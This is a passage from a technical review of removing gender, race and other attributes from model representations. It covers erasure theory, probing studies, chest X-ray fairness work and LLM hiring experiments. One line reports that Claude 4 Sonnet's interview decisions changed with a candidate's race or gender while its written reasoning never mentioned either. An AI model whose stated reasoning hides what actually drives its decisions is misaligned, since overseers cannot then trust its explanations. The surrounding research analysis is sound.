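average ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

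The first term rewards a code that keeps everything the decoder needs, and the second penalises any dependence on the attribute. In the circles example, the code could be the angle. The decoder would get the radius from the person's gender and rebuild the vector exactly, so both terms would be zero.

Their theorem describes this ideal case. It assumes that each representation is X = f(U, C), where C is the attribute and U is everything else, that different combinations of U and C always give different representations, and that U is independent of C. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and the code Z is independent of C, then

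I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U),

where H is entropy, the number of bits needed to describe a variable on average. The proof is short. Because Z is computed from X and independent of C,

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

If reconstruction is perfect, Z and C together determine X, so the last term is zero. No other code that is computed from X without randomness and is independent of C can retain more information about X.

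The theorem shows that a code satisfying both conditions loses nothing except the attribute. Because it assumes independence, it does not show that the method removes the attribute.

The assumption that U is independent of C is unrealistic for Bias in Bios, because a person's profession belongs to U and some professions have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues simulated such violations with a U of three numbers, one of which they made increasingly dependent on a four-valued attribute. The probe stayed at chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code, while the third became gradually harder to recover. The method loses the part of the content that indicates the attribute, but it loses little when the dependence is mild.

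The encoder can also retain information without keeping it readable. Because the decoder receives each person's gender, the encoder could use one code for men and another for women. In the circles example, it could turn every woman's angle by 90 degrees. Both terms of the loss would still be zero, but if the angle indicated profession, a head that was not given the person's gender would confuse one profession with another. Simai and colleagues rule this out by also assuming that no rearrangement of U's values leaves its distribution unchanged. The circles violate this assumption because every angle is equally common.

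They also use the model for what they call steering, which depends on that assumption. They give the decoder the other gender, and it produces a version of the representation that should differ only in gender.

### Gender and profession on Bias in Bios

The next table compares the methods on Bias in Bios, using BERT without fine-tuning. The 2025 results come from Saillenfest and Lemberger and the 2026 results from Simai and colleagues, who read some of theirs off a graph. All figures are probe accuracies in per cent, and guessing the more common gender gives about 54:

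| Method | Test | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 2025 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 2025 | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 2025 | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 2025 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| LEACE and LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 2025 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 2026 | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 2026 | about 56 | about 61 |
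| Conditional autoencoder | 2026 | about 56 | about 74 |

Saillenfest and Lemberger used a standard neural network from scikit-learn as their probe and averaged five runs. Simai and colleagues used probes with five hidden layers and took the highest gender accuracy from three attempts. They also trained every erasure model five times and reported the run with the best trade-off, which makes their results look better than a typical run would.

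The autoencoder's advantage is too large for these differences to explain easily. It kept 74% accuracy on professions against the stronger probe, while LEOPARD kept 65.5% against the weaker one. LEOPARD also did worse than the autoencoder in Simai and colleagues' own tests. The ranking of LEOPARD and Obliviator is less certain because their figures in the table come from different tests.

The ranking also depends on the measure. FaRM hid gender better than the 50-dimensional version of LEOPARD by description length (237,000 bits against 194,000), but the final probe predicted gender more accurately from FaRM's vectors.

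On other language models, the autoencoder left profession accuracy at about 70% and gender accuracy at about 58% for GPT-2, and at about 76% and 57% for DeepSeek. For LLaMA, profession accuracy was about 81%, but gender accuracy was still 63%, nine points above guessing.

### The limits of perfect erasure

*Perfect erasure* means that the edited representation Z contains no information at all about the attribute A, so I(Z; A) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), by Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, gives an upper limit on how much of the original representation X can then survive:

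I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A).

For example, suppose the men's vectors lie at eight equally likely points on the inner circle and the women's at the same eight angles on the outer one. Describing a vector takes four bits, three for the angle and one for gender. Perfect erasure can keep at most three bits, and keeping only the angle reaches that limit.

If an edit keeps more, the excess has to come from the attribute:

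I(Z; A) ≥ I(Z; X) − H(X | A).

An edit that keeps 3.5 bits in this example must therefore reveal at least half a bit about gender.

Reaching the limit is easy when the groups' distributions are rearrangements of each other, meaning that their possible vectors have the same list of probabilities. One can then pair each man's vector with an equally likely woman's vector and give both the same code. Otherwise, according to the paper, perfect erasure is still possible but the limit cannot be reached.

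That is true for edits without randomness, but too pessimistic for random ones, which the paper also uses. Suppose the men have two possible vectors with probabilities ½ and ½, and the women have two others with probabilities ¾ and ¼. Three codes are enough to reach the limit:

| Code | Probability in each group | A man's vector | A woman's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | First | First |
| 2 | ¼ | Second | First |
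| 3 | ¼ | Second | Second |

A man with the second vector gets code 2 or 3 with equal probability, and a woman with the first vector gets code 1 two thirds of the time and code 2 otherwise. Both groups have the same distribution of codes, so the code carries no information about gender. Anyone who knows both the code and the person's gender can recover the vector exactly. The code therefore keeps all of H(X | A), about 0.91 bits.

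Like the autoencoder's theorem, this limit concerns only the number of bits kept, not whether a head can use them. If all vectors are equally likely, giving a male nurse and a female surgeon the same code keeps as many bits as giving the same code to a man and a woman in the same profession.

The theory also assumes a finite set of possible vectors, and the paper's erasure method needs the probability of each, which is realistic only in simulations. On artificial vectors of three numbers, the method erased the attribute perfectly, and it reached the upper limit when the groups' distributions matched. INLP and LEACE leaked a lot of information about the attribute, while FaRM and KRaM hid it but lost much of the other information. Real word and text vectors required estimating the distributions from samples, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still leaked less than the others.

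### From the ideal solution to a trained network

The other methods have the same gap. HSIC and MMD indicate independence when they are zero for the whole population, but training only lowers an estimate from a sample and may stop at a poor solution. Akbari and colleagues say a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure, comparable to the one LEACE gives for linear probes, remains an open problem.

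Simai and colleagues also prove that if X is reconstructed with an average squared error of ε, and a change in X changes the recovered U by at most L times as much, then one can recover U with an average squared error of at most L²ε. This bound limits how much useful content the code loses, but not how much it reveals about the attribute, so the evidence for erasure has to come from experiments.

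Three more kinds of probe predicted gender on Bias in Bios with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 53.7%. On the tweets with the mention task, where guessing gives 50.1%, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar training examples, reached 57.3%.

For the tweets, they also tested independence directly. They computed the HSIC between the codes and the race labels, then shuffled the labels 500 times and recomputed it. If the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. They did this for 20 separate samples of each size, at a level where about one in 20 would fail by chance:

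| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, both tasks | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, mention task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, sentiment task | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The autoencoder removed most of the dependence, but with 5,000 tweets the test rejected independence at least half the time. The codes therefore still carry some information about the race labels. The paper reports no such test for gender in the biographies.

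## Whether an encoded attribute changes decisions

A probe can't show whether the model's own head uses gender or race, so researchers disagree about how concerning an encoded attribute is. Since 2020, several groups have studied the question by changing what a representation contains and checking whether the model's output changes.

### Two views of an encoded attribute

Gichoya and colleagues consider an encoded attribute a hazard in itself. They found that networks trained to detect disease in X-rays also encoded race, even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. A prediction head learns to use whatever lowers its training loss, so it can use race as a shortcut if race is associated with the disease in the training data and is easier to read from the representation. Radiologists would struggle to notice this, since they can't see race in an X-ray.

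On the opposing view, encoding alone says nothing about reliance. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, argue that the head decides which information counts, because it gives each feature a weight. Two tasks can share all their features and still have nothing to do with each other. Here is a small example, with four equally common vectors of two numbers:

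| Vector (x₁, x₂) | Disease head, x₁ + x₂ | Race probe, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, ill | 1, group A |
| (0, 1) | 1, ill | −1, group B |
| (0, −1) | −1, healthy | 1, group A |
| (−1, 0) | −1, healthy | −1, group B |

The probe identifies everyone's race from the same two numbers that the head uses, yet the head gives both groups the same scores. In general, if a linear head has weights w and race lies along a direction v of length one, deleting that direction changes a person's score by

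−(w · v)(v · h(x)).

The scoring weights w are (1, 1) and the race direction v points along (1, −1), so w · v is zero and removing the race direction changes no score. A probe finds v without using w, so it can't measure how much the scores depend on race.

Parikh and colleagues add that the features needed for a diagnosis may also reveal a patient's group, so removing them can worsen the diagnosis and even violate equalized odds.

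The two views are compatible because the first is about heads that someone might train, and the second is about the head a model already has. In the example, a new head trained on data where group A is ill more often could immediately use x₁ − x₂.

### Removing a property and watching the output

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed a direct test of whether a model relies on a property: remove the property from the model's vectors, then pass the edited vectors to the model's original head. The property is removed with INLP, which repeatedly deletes the direction a linear probe uses to predict it. If the head relies on the property, its performance should drop.

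Any edit to a model's vectors can hurt its performance, so "Amnesic Probing" adds two controls when it removes a property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The first deletes the same number of random directions for comparison. The second restores the property by attaching its true value to each edited vector and retraining the layers above. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop. If it doesn't, INLP must have removed something else as well.

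They tested grammatical properties in BERT, whose head predicts words. With the word itself visible in the input, BERT predicted it correctly about 94% of the time before any edit. These are the results, in per cent except for the number of directions:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
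| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The head clearly uses parts of speech, because removing them did far more harm than removing random directions. A probe could also detect phrase boundaries well above chance, but removing them did no harm. The test shows little about grammatical relations, because INLP deleted nearly all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors to remove them, and deleting random directions did almost as much harm.

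Whether a property affects predictions also depends on the input. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends. Removing random directions from the representation lowered it by at most 0.4 points.

They also report that a property's probe accuracy is almost uncorrelated with its importance for predicting words. This result depends on how the probe is scored. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but always guessing the most common label is right 86.1% of the time. When the six properties are ranked by how much the probe's accuracy exceeds that of such a guess, the rank correlation with the loss of word-prediction accuracy is 0.77. Six properties are too few for either correlation to be strong evidence. The phrase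 boundaries are better evidence that a head can fail to use information that a probe finds.

The test's reliability depends on how precisely the property is removed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with LEACE and with deleting the difference between group means. In two of three cases, random deletion hurt the main task more than INLP did, which would wrongly suggest that the model does not use the property. This never happened with the other two methods, which are more precise, and performance also recovered better with them when the researchers restored the property.

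These properties are not protected attributes, but the same reasoning applies to gender. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing the gender information in a language model's input vectors changed the bias in its later behaviour, which suggests that the model relies on that information.

### Keeping the encoder and retraining the head

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested whether a hidden attribute can become a problem later. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from the biographies in Bias in Bios, using four versions of the training data. They balanced two versions, one by discarding biographies and the other by duplicating them, and deleted first names and words such as "she" and "husband" from a third.

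They then froze each encoder and trained a new head on the original, unbalanced biographies. As a measure of bias, they correlated each profession's true positive gap with its share of women. To measure how easily a probe finds gender, they used *compression*, which is how many times shorter the probe makes a message listing everyone's gender:

| Data for training the encoder | Compression of gender | Bias with the first head | Bias with the new head |
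|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by duplicating | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words deleted | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Balancing the data by discarding examples more than halved the bias but hardly changed how much gender information the encoder contained. Training the new head on unbalanced data brought most of the bias back. This supports the hazard view, and it matters because companies often reuse an encoder for a new task. But on another of the paper's measures, sufficiency, which compares the true professions of men and women who receive the same prediction, bias rose only from 1.22 to 1.32, compared with 9.70 for the original data.

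The experiment also supports the opposing view. In a further test, Orgad and colleagues kept RoBERTa's pretrained weights fixed and trained only a head, using the data balanced by discarding examples. Compression of gender in this encoder was 10.12, the highest in the study, but the bias was only 0.15. Training on balanced data can therefore produce a head that makes little use of gender, even when gender is very easy to extract from the encoder.

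Both ways of balancing gave every profession equal numbers of men and women, but they had very different effects. Duplicating biographies barely reduced the bias and doubled the compression of gender. Perhaps the network memorised the few women in male-dominated professions after training on their repeated biographies, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that compression is a useful warning sign of bias that may return. The evidence is stronger for their second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, where compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical sentences. For professions, it accounted for 5% of the variation in the bias measure above with the first heads and 30% with the new ones. The encoder with the least gender information also ended up about as biased by that measure as the one trained on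 data balanced by discarding examples.

### Varying how strongly an X-ray model encodes age

Many chest X-ray models both encode race and make different errors for different racial groups. The encoding does not necessarily explain the errors, because the groups in the test data also differ in other ways. In the Boston hospital data that Glocker and colleagues used, 16% of Black patients' scans showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 27% of white patients' scans, and the Black patients were younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test sets to even out such differences, part of the gaps in true and false positive rates disappeared. That part came from the composition of the test data, so the model's encoding of race isn't needed to explain it.

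Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, varied how strongly an encoder represents an attribute. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion) and added a second head that predicts age. A positive weight on this head's gradient makes the encoder represent age more strongly, while a negative weight makes the training adversarial, which weakens the encoding of age. They trained 125 models, using five random seeds for each of 25 weights.

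For every model, the researchers measured the average error of a linear probe's estimate of age. They also measured unfairness, meaning how much the model's true and false positive rates changed with age. With ordinary training, the probe's error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a network trained directly on age. If unfairness falls steadily as the probe's error rises, the models are probably using age as a shortcut.

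They repeated this with three versions of the training data:

| Training data | Mean age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation between probe error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 3 years | −0.22 |
| Biased on purpose | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Balanced | About none | 0.12, not significant |

With balanced training data, encoding age more strongly did not make the models less fair. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, error rates changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data. The amount of age information in a representation is therefore a poor guide to fairness unless one also knows what data the head was trained on.

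Brown and colleagues found a shortcut for race as well, in models that detect an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (rank correlation 0.47), and some fairer models were just as accurate as the original. They found no clear shortcut in a model that recognises acne from photographs. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and its error rates changed by up to 53% per decade of age. But weakening the encoding of age did not reliably make the model fairer (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The error rates may vary with age because acne looks different in older people, or because the data contain too few older people with acne.

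Changing the gradient in this test retrains the whole encoder, so models that encode less information about age may also differ in other ways, and some of them detected effusion less well. The result therefore applies to a training procedure rather than to one finished model. Brown and colleagues also note that a significant correlation shows that a shortcut exists but not how large its effect is.

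### Fairness at another hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, ran a much larger comparison of 3,456 models trained on X-rays from the Boston hospital. Among ordinarily trained models with different settings, stronger encoding of an attribute went with larger gaps between groups in how often the models missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models that decide whether an X-ray is free of disease, 0.71 for race in models that detect effusion, and 0.59 for sex in models that detect a collapsed lung.

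Differences in what the studies compared may explain why these correlations seem to contradict the finding that equal encoding can go with very different levels of fairness. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, so the same shortcuts were available to all of them. Brown and colleagues also found a correlation in that situation, and it vanished only when they balanced the data. Yang and colleagues caution that a model may encode an attribute without using it. They varied general training settings, so something else about those settings could have affected both encoding and fairness.

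Their strongest argument for the hazard view is that fairness at one hospital often failed to carry over to others. Methods that remove shortcuts, including adversarial training, made models fairer on new patients from the same hospital, with little loss of accuracy. But the correlation between the models' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere was negative for five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and weakly positive for three. It was 0.98 for age and effusion, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

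Models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. One likely reason is that shortcuts rely on a correlation between an attribute and a disease, which can differ between hospitals. A head that uses age may make few extra errors at the hospital where it was trained and many at another.

### Removing characteristics from fixed X-ray vectors

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and compared 24 patient characteristics. For each characteristic, they measured how well a linear probe could predict it from the encoder's vectors. They then subtracted the part of the vectors that the characteristic predicts linearly and retrained a linear classifier for each of ten X-ray findings. They used the drop in each classifier's AUROC to measure how much it depended on the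 characteristic.

Across six encoders, the probe's AUROC for sex was 0.942, but removing sex lowered the classifiers' AUROC by less than 0.001. For race, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. The probe detected heart failure less well, with an AUROC of 0.774, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The association between a characteristic and a finding in the patient data explained about half the variation in these drops. Among characteristics with two values, the probe's score explained almost no additional variation.

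The original classifier could have used race even if removing it caused only a small drop in performance. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so the drop measures how much of the lost information other features cannot replace. If the original classifier had used race as a rough sign of heart failure, retraining could have shifted it to more direct signs with almost no loss in performance. A nonlinear probe could also still recover race from the edited vectors, with an AUROC of 0.91. But when they used nonlinear removal, sex and race still had the smallest effects of the five characteristics they tested.

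Removing race also left the gap in AUROC between racial groups almost unchanged. The average difference between the groups with the highest and lowest AUROC was 0.071 before the edit and 0.070 after. Removing heart failure and an irregular heartbeat widened it to 0.079. Kim and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from differences in findings between groups and from chance variation in the smaller groups.

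Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, got a different result with a different measure of fairness. They used LEACE to remove sex, race and age together from the vectors of two X-ray encoders, and trained new heads with one hidden layer. They then measured *underdiagnosis*, the share of ill patients whom a model labels healthy. The table gives each group's difference from patients aged 60 to 80, or from white patients for race, in percentage points:

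| Group | BiomedCLIP, before → after | RAD-DINO, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16.7 → 5.4 | 13.6 → 10.1 |
| 40 to 60 | 8.6 → 3.5 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Black patients | 9.5 → 4.4 | 10.6 → 9.6 |

For patients under 40, the improvement was consistent across three runs. The change for Black patients on BiomedCLIP was not statistically clear. For patients over 80, the BiomedCLIP gap reversed, from 2.7 points below the comparison group to 3.5 points above it. The edit lowered the average AUROC by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO.

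The two studies used different patients and heads, but their different measures may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a head adds the same amount to every young patient's score for "healthy". The order of the young patients' scores stays the same, so the AUROC within that group does too. But more ill young patients now score above the cut-off, and the model wrongly classifies them as healthy. Removing age could undo this shift without changing any group's AUROC. Kim and colleagues did find larger gaps at a fixed cut-off (about 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race) than in AUROC.

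Askari and Golnari's results suggest that the heads used information about age. The evidence is inconclusive because they removed three attributes at once and did not compare this edit with removing random directions. They also fitted LEACE on all the patients, including those in the test set, so the benefit for new patients could be smaller.

In the same study, encoded demographics did not make it easier to identify a patient as part of the training data, which is the aim of a *membership inference* attack. After the edit, the attack's AUROC against heads with a hidden layer went from 0.698 to 0.700 on BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 on RAD-DINO. Patients whose sex, race or age was easier to read were also no easier to identify. The type of head had a much larger effect. Using a linear head on RAD-DINO lowered the attack's AUROC to 0.694 with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. A nonlinear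 probe could still identify sex on RAD-DINO after the edit, with an AUROC of 0.994, so these results don't show what complete erasure would do.

### Race and gender in simulated hiring

With text, researchers can change the attribute and keep the rest of the input the same. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs from information technology and asked whether to interview each candidate. They presented every CV under names suggesting a Black or a white candidate, and a man or a woman, so if the decision changed with the name, the name caused the change.

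All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the four open-weight models invited Black and white candidates at rates within two percentage points of each other. Adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture raised the gap to as much as 11 points, in favour of Black candidates. With the same details added, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

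Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

To intervene inside the open-weight models, they computed average hidden vectors for the two groups from a separate set of artificial examples. They divided the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of each number and rescaled the result to a direction u of length one. At every layer and every word-piece, they then replaced the vector h with

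h′ = h − (h · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values along u. This gives everyone the same neutral value along u. They did this for race and gender at once, without retraining the model.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below one. The edit also worked when the CVs contained no names but mentioned membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly white university. Before the edit, gaps reached 7.6 points in this and another difficult test. The researchers had derived the direction from explicit signs of race, so its effect here suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

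This is good evidence that the directions carry information the decisions depend on. But the edit had other effects too. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and the last column gives the share of candidates invited when the prompt included company details:

| Model | MMLU, before → after | Candidates invited, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 39.7 → 32.9 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 → 75.2 | 79.6 → 79.3 |
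| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 → 76.2 | 83.1 → 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 → 69.5 | 53.5 → 67.0 |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in invitation rates mainly to correcting bias. That seems doubtful for Gemma-3 12B, whose rate rose by 13.5 points. If two equally large groups differ by 12 points, moving both to the same rate in between shifts the average by at most 6 points, so the edit probably also made this model more likely to invite candidates regardless of group.

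The edit also does not erase race. Dividing by the standard deviations usually makes u point in a different direction from the difference between the group means, so the means can still differ after the edit and a linear probe may still detect race. The decisions still became nearly equal, as one would expect if the models relied on race mostly through u.

### What justifies saying that a model uses an attribute

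To show that an encoded attribute affects a finished model's decisions, researchers have to change the attribute, keep the rest of the model the same, and see the decisions change. Swapping the names on a CV is the cleanest way to do this, because it requires no assumptions about where the model stores race. If the decision changes, it depends on the name, and repeating the test with many names and with other signals, such as colleges, shows whether race is the common factor.

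Nobody can produce the X-ray that the same patient would have had with a different race, so tests in medical imaging usually have to edit the encoded attribute in the model's representation. The edited representation should be passed to the model's original head, because a retrained one may have learned to work around the missing information. The test should also compare the effects with those of random edits of the same size, and report changes in decisions and error rates for each group as well as overall accuracy.

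Even a well-controlled edit also removes whatever correlates with the attribute. If Black patients more often have X-rays from portable machines, deleting the direction for race may also delete the features that distinguish portable X-rays. The result would then show that the head uses something associated with race, and researchers would have to compare patients imaged on the same type of machine to find out what it is.

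A null result is harder to interpret. If deleting v changes none of a linear head's scores, that head does not use v. A head with hidden layers may still use nonlinear information about the attribute that the edit left behind. Before concluding that such a head does not use the attribute, the researcher would need to apply a stronger form of erasure and check it with a nonlinear probe.

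## What removal costs when the attribute and the task are associated

When the label is more common in one group than in another, removing gender or race completely can make a classifier less accurate and, by some criteria, less fair. If a disease is more common in men than in women, for example, whether someone has it is evidence of their sex. A representation with no information about sex therefore can't support accurate predictions of the disease for both men and women.

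### A lower limit on errors

Let π₀ and π₁ be the *base rates*, which are the shares of each group whose true label is positive, and let e₀ and e₁ be the groups' error rates. As Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved, any head that receives a representation independent of the group must satisfy

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Parikh and colleagues also credit this bound to McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019), in *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*.

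Because the representation has the same distribution in both groups, the head gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group, r. In the first group, the true share of positives is π₀, so the head must misclassify at least |r − π₀| of the group. In the second group, where the true share is π₁, it must misclassify at least |r − π₁|. By the triangle inequality, the two groups' error rates add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|.

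Suppose 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have a disease. The error rates must then sum to at least 30%, and at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or more. Here are three of the best possible heads:

| Share of each group predicted ill | Errors among men | Errors among women | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 missed | 0 | 40% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
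| 35% | 15 missed | 15 false alarms | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% |
| 50% | 0 | 30 false alarms | 100% / 100% | 0% / 38% |

All three satisfy demographic parity, but none satisfies equalized odds. A better head couldn't fix this. If both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), the share of group a that receives a positive prediction is π_a · TPR + (1 − π_a) · FPR, and the demographic parity gap is

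|π₀ − π₁| · |TPR − FPR|.

With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the head would label 50% of the men and 26% of the women ill. When the base rates differ, this gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the predictions are unrelated to who is ill.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) uses a causal model of dataset bias to reach a related result. It calls a method effective if it removes sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded, and harmless if it keeps the information the task needs. It proves that no method can be both effective and harmless when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

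### Removal over the whole population or within each label

Parikh and colleagues compare two goals for removal. *Whole-population removal* makes the representation's distribution the same in both groups. *Within-label removal* makes it the same only among people who share a task label, which eliminates conditional leakage. A head that receives only the representation then satisfies demographic parity under whole-population removal and equalized odds under within-label removal.

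They tested both on five tabular datasets, using fair normalizing flows, a method that estimates each group's distribution and learns transformations that make the distributions match. On Dutch census data, the task was to predict whether someone has a high-level occupation. To widen the difference in base rates, the researchers discarded half of the women who had one, which left base rates of 20% for women and 62% for men. These are the results, averaged over three runs:

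| Removal | AUROC for occupation | Probe AUROC for sex | Probe AUROC within labels | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Whole population | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Within labels | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Whole-population removal nearly eliminated the parity gap but made the equalized-odds gap six times as large. It also made sex slightly easier to predict among people with the same label, although a probe that pooled the labels was almost at chance. The equalized-odds gap after removal grows with the difference in base rates, but even on the original data it was 0.27.

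The bound explains only part of the lost accuracy. On the original Dutch data, where the base rates differ by about 0.29, the two error rates summed to 0.70. Much of the loss seems to come from matching the whole representation. When Parikh and colleagues matched only the distributions of the model's final scores, the AUROC for occupation on the modified data was 0.81 instead of 0.71. The equalized-odds gap was still 0.26, as expected, because that conflict concerns the predictions.

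Whole-population removal also raised the equalized-odds gap on three of the other four datasets. On the fourth, COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Some of these results depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction. On the American census data, the gap after whole-population removal was 0.40 at the cut-off the researchers chose, but 0.06 at the usual cut-off of 0.5, where the model made few positive predictions. On the Dutch data, the gap was still large (0.22) at the usual cut-off.

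The figures for within-label removal are less certain. The main results show an equalized-odds gap of 0.03 on the Dutch data and 0.08 on the American data, but the paper's list of individual runs gives 0.06 to 0.07 and 0.41 to 0.48. Those runs also have much more conditional leakage, so they may come from a different version of the method. The two sets of figures agree for whole-population removal.

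Within-label removal can also discard useful information. Suppose a disease tends to be more severe in men. Making the representations of ill men and ill women alike then requires giving some severely ill men the same representation as moderately ill women. A doctor who relied on that representation could no longer tell how ill these patients were.

### Sex in chest X-rays

The same study applied both kinds of removal to chest X-rays. The tasks were to detect fluid in the lungs (edema) and an enlarged heart, and the researchers again discarded half of the positive images of women:

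| Task | Removal | AUROC for task | Probe AUROC for sex | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | None | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Edema | Whole population | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Edema | Within labels | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart | None | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Enlarged heart | Whole population | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Enlarged heart | Within labels | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

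Within-label removal again produced the smallest equalized-odds gap, but here whole-population removal roughly halved the gap instead of enlarging it. The base rates differed much less than in the Dutch data, by about 10 percentage points for edema and 8 for an enlarged heart. The untreated networks also had parity gaps larger than these differences, so they exaggerated the association between sex and disease. Both kinds of removal corrected this exaggeration.

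Whole-population removal made the edema model overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's. The average of outcome minus predicted risk was about one percentage point higher for men than for women in the untreated model, and ten points higher after removal.

Sex was still detectable in all these X-ray representations. In a separate trial on edema, Parikh and colleagues tried many removal methods with the original base rates and one training run per setting:

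| Method | AUROC for edema | Best probe's AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| LEACE | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| LEACE with added nonlinear features | 0.818–0.836 | 0.831–0.905 |
| LEOPARD | 0.829–0.834 | 0.834–0.876 |
| Prototype method of Zemel and colleagues | 0.834–0.836 | 0.610–0.758 |
| Fair normalizing flows | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| Penalty on HSIC | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
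| Penalty on MMD | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| Obliviator | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

The first five removal methods all failed the researchers' test for removal. LEACE had no effect on the best probe, which was nonlinear. Adding nonlinear features brought linear probes close to chance, but other probes could still predict sex easily. Obliviator removed the information about sex but lowered the AUROC for edema by at least 0.08. One setting each of the HSIC and MMD penalties passed, and both compressed the representation to two numbers. Compression may explain part of their success, since a network that compressed the representation without trying to remove sex reached a probe AUROC as low as 0.554. The trial had only one run per setting, so it is weak evidence of how these methods rank in general.

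### What the task label already reveals

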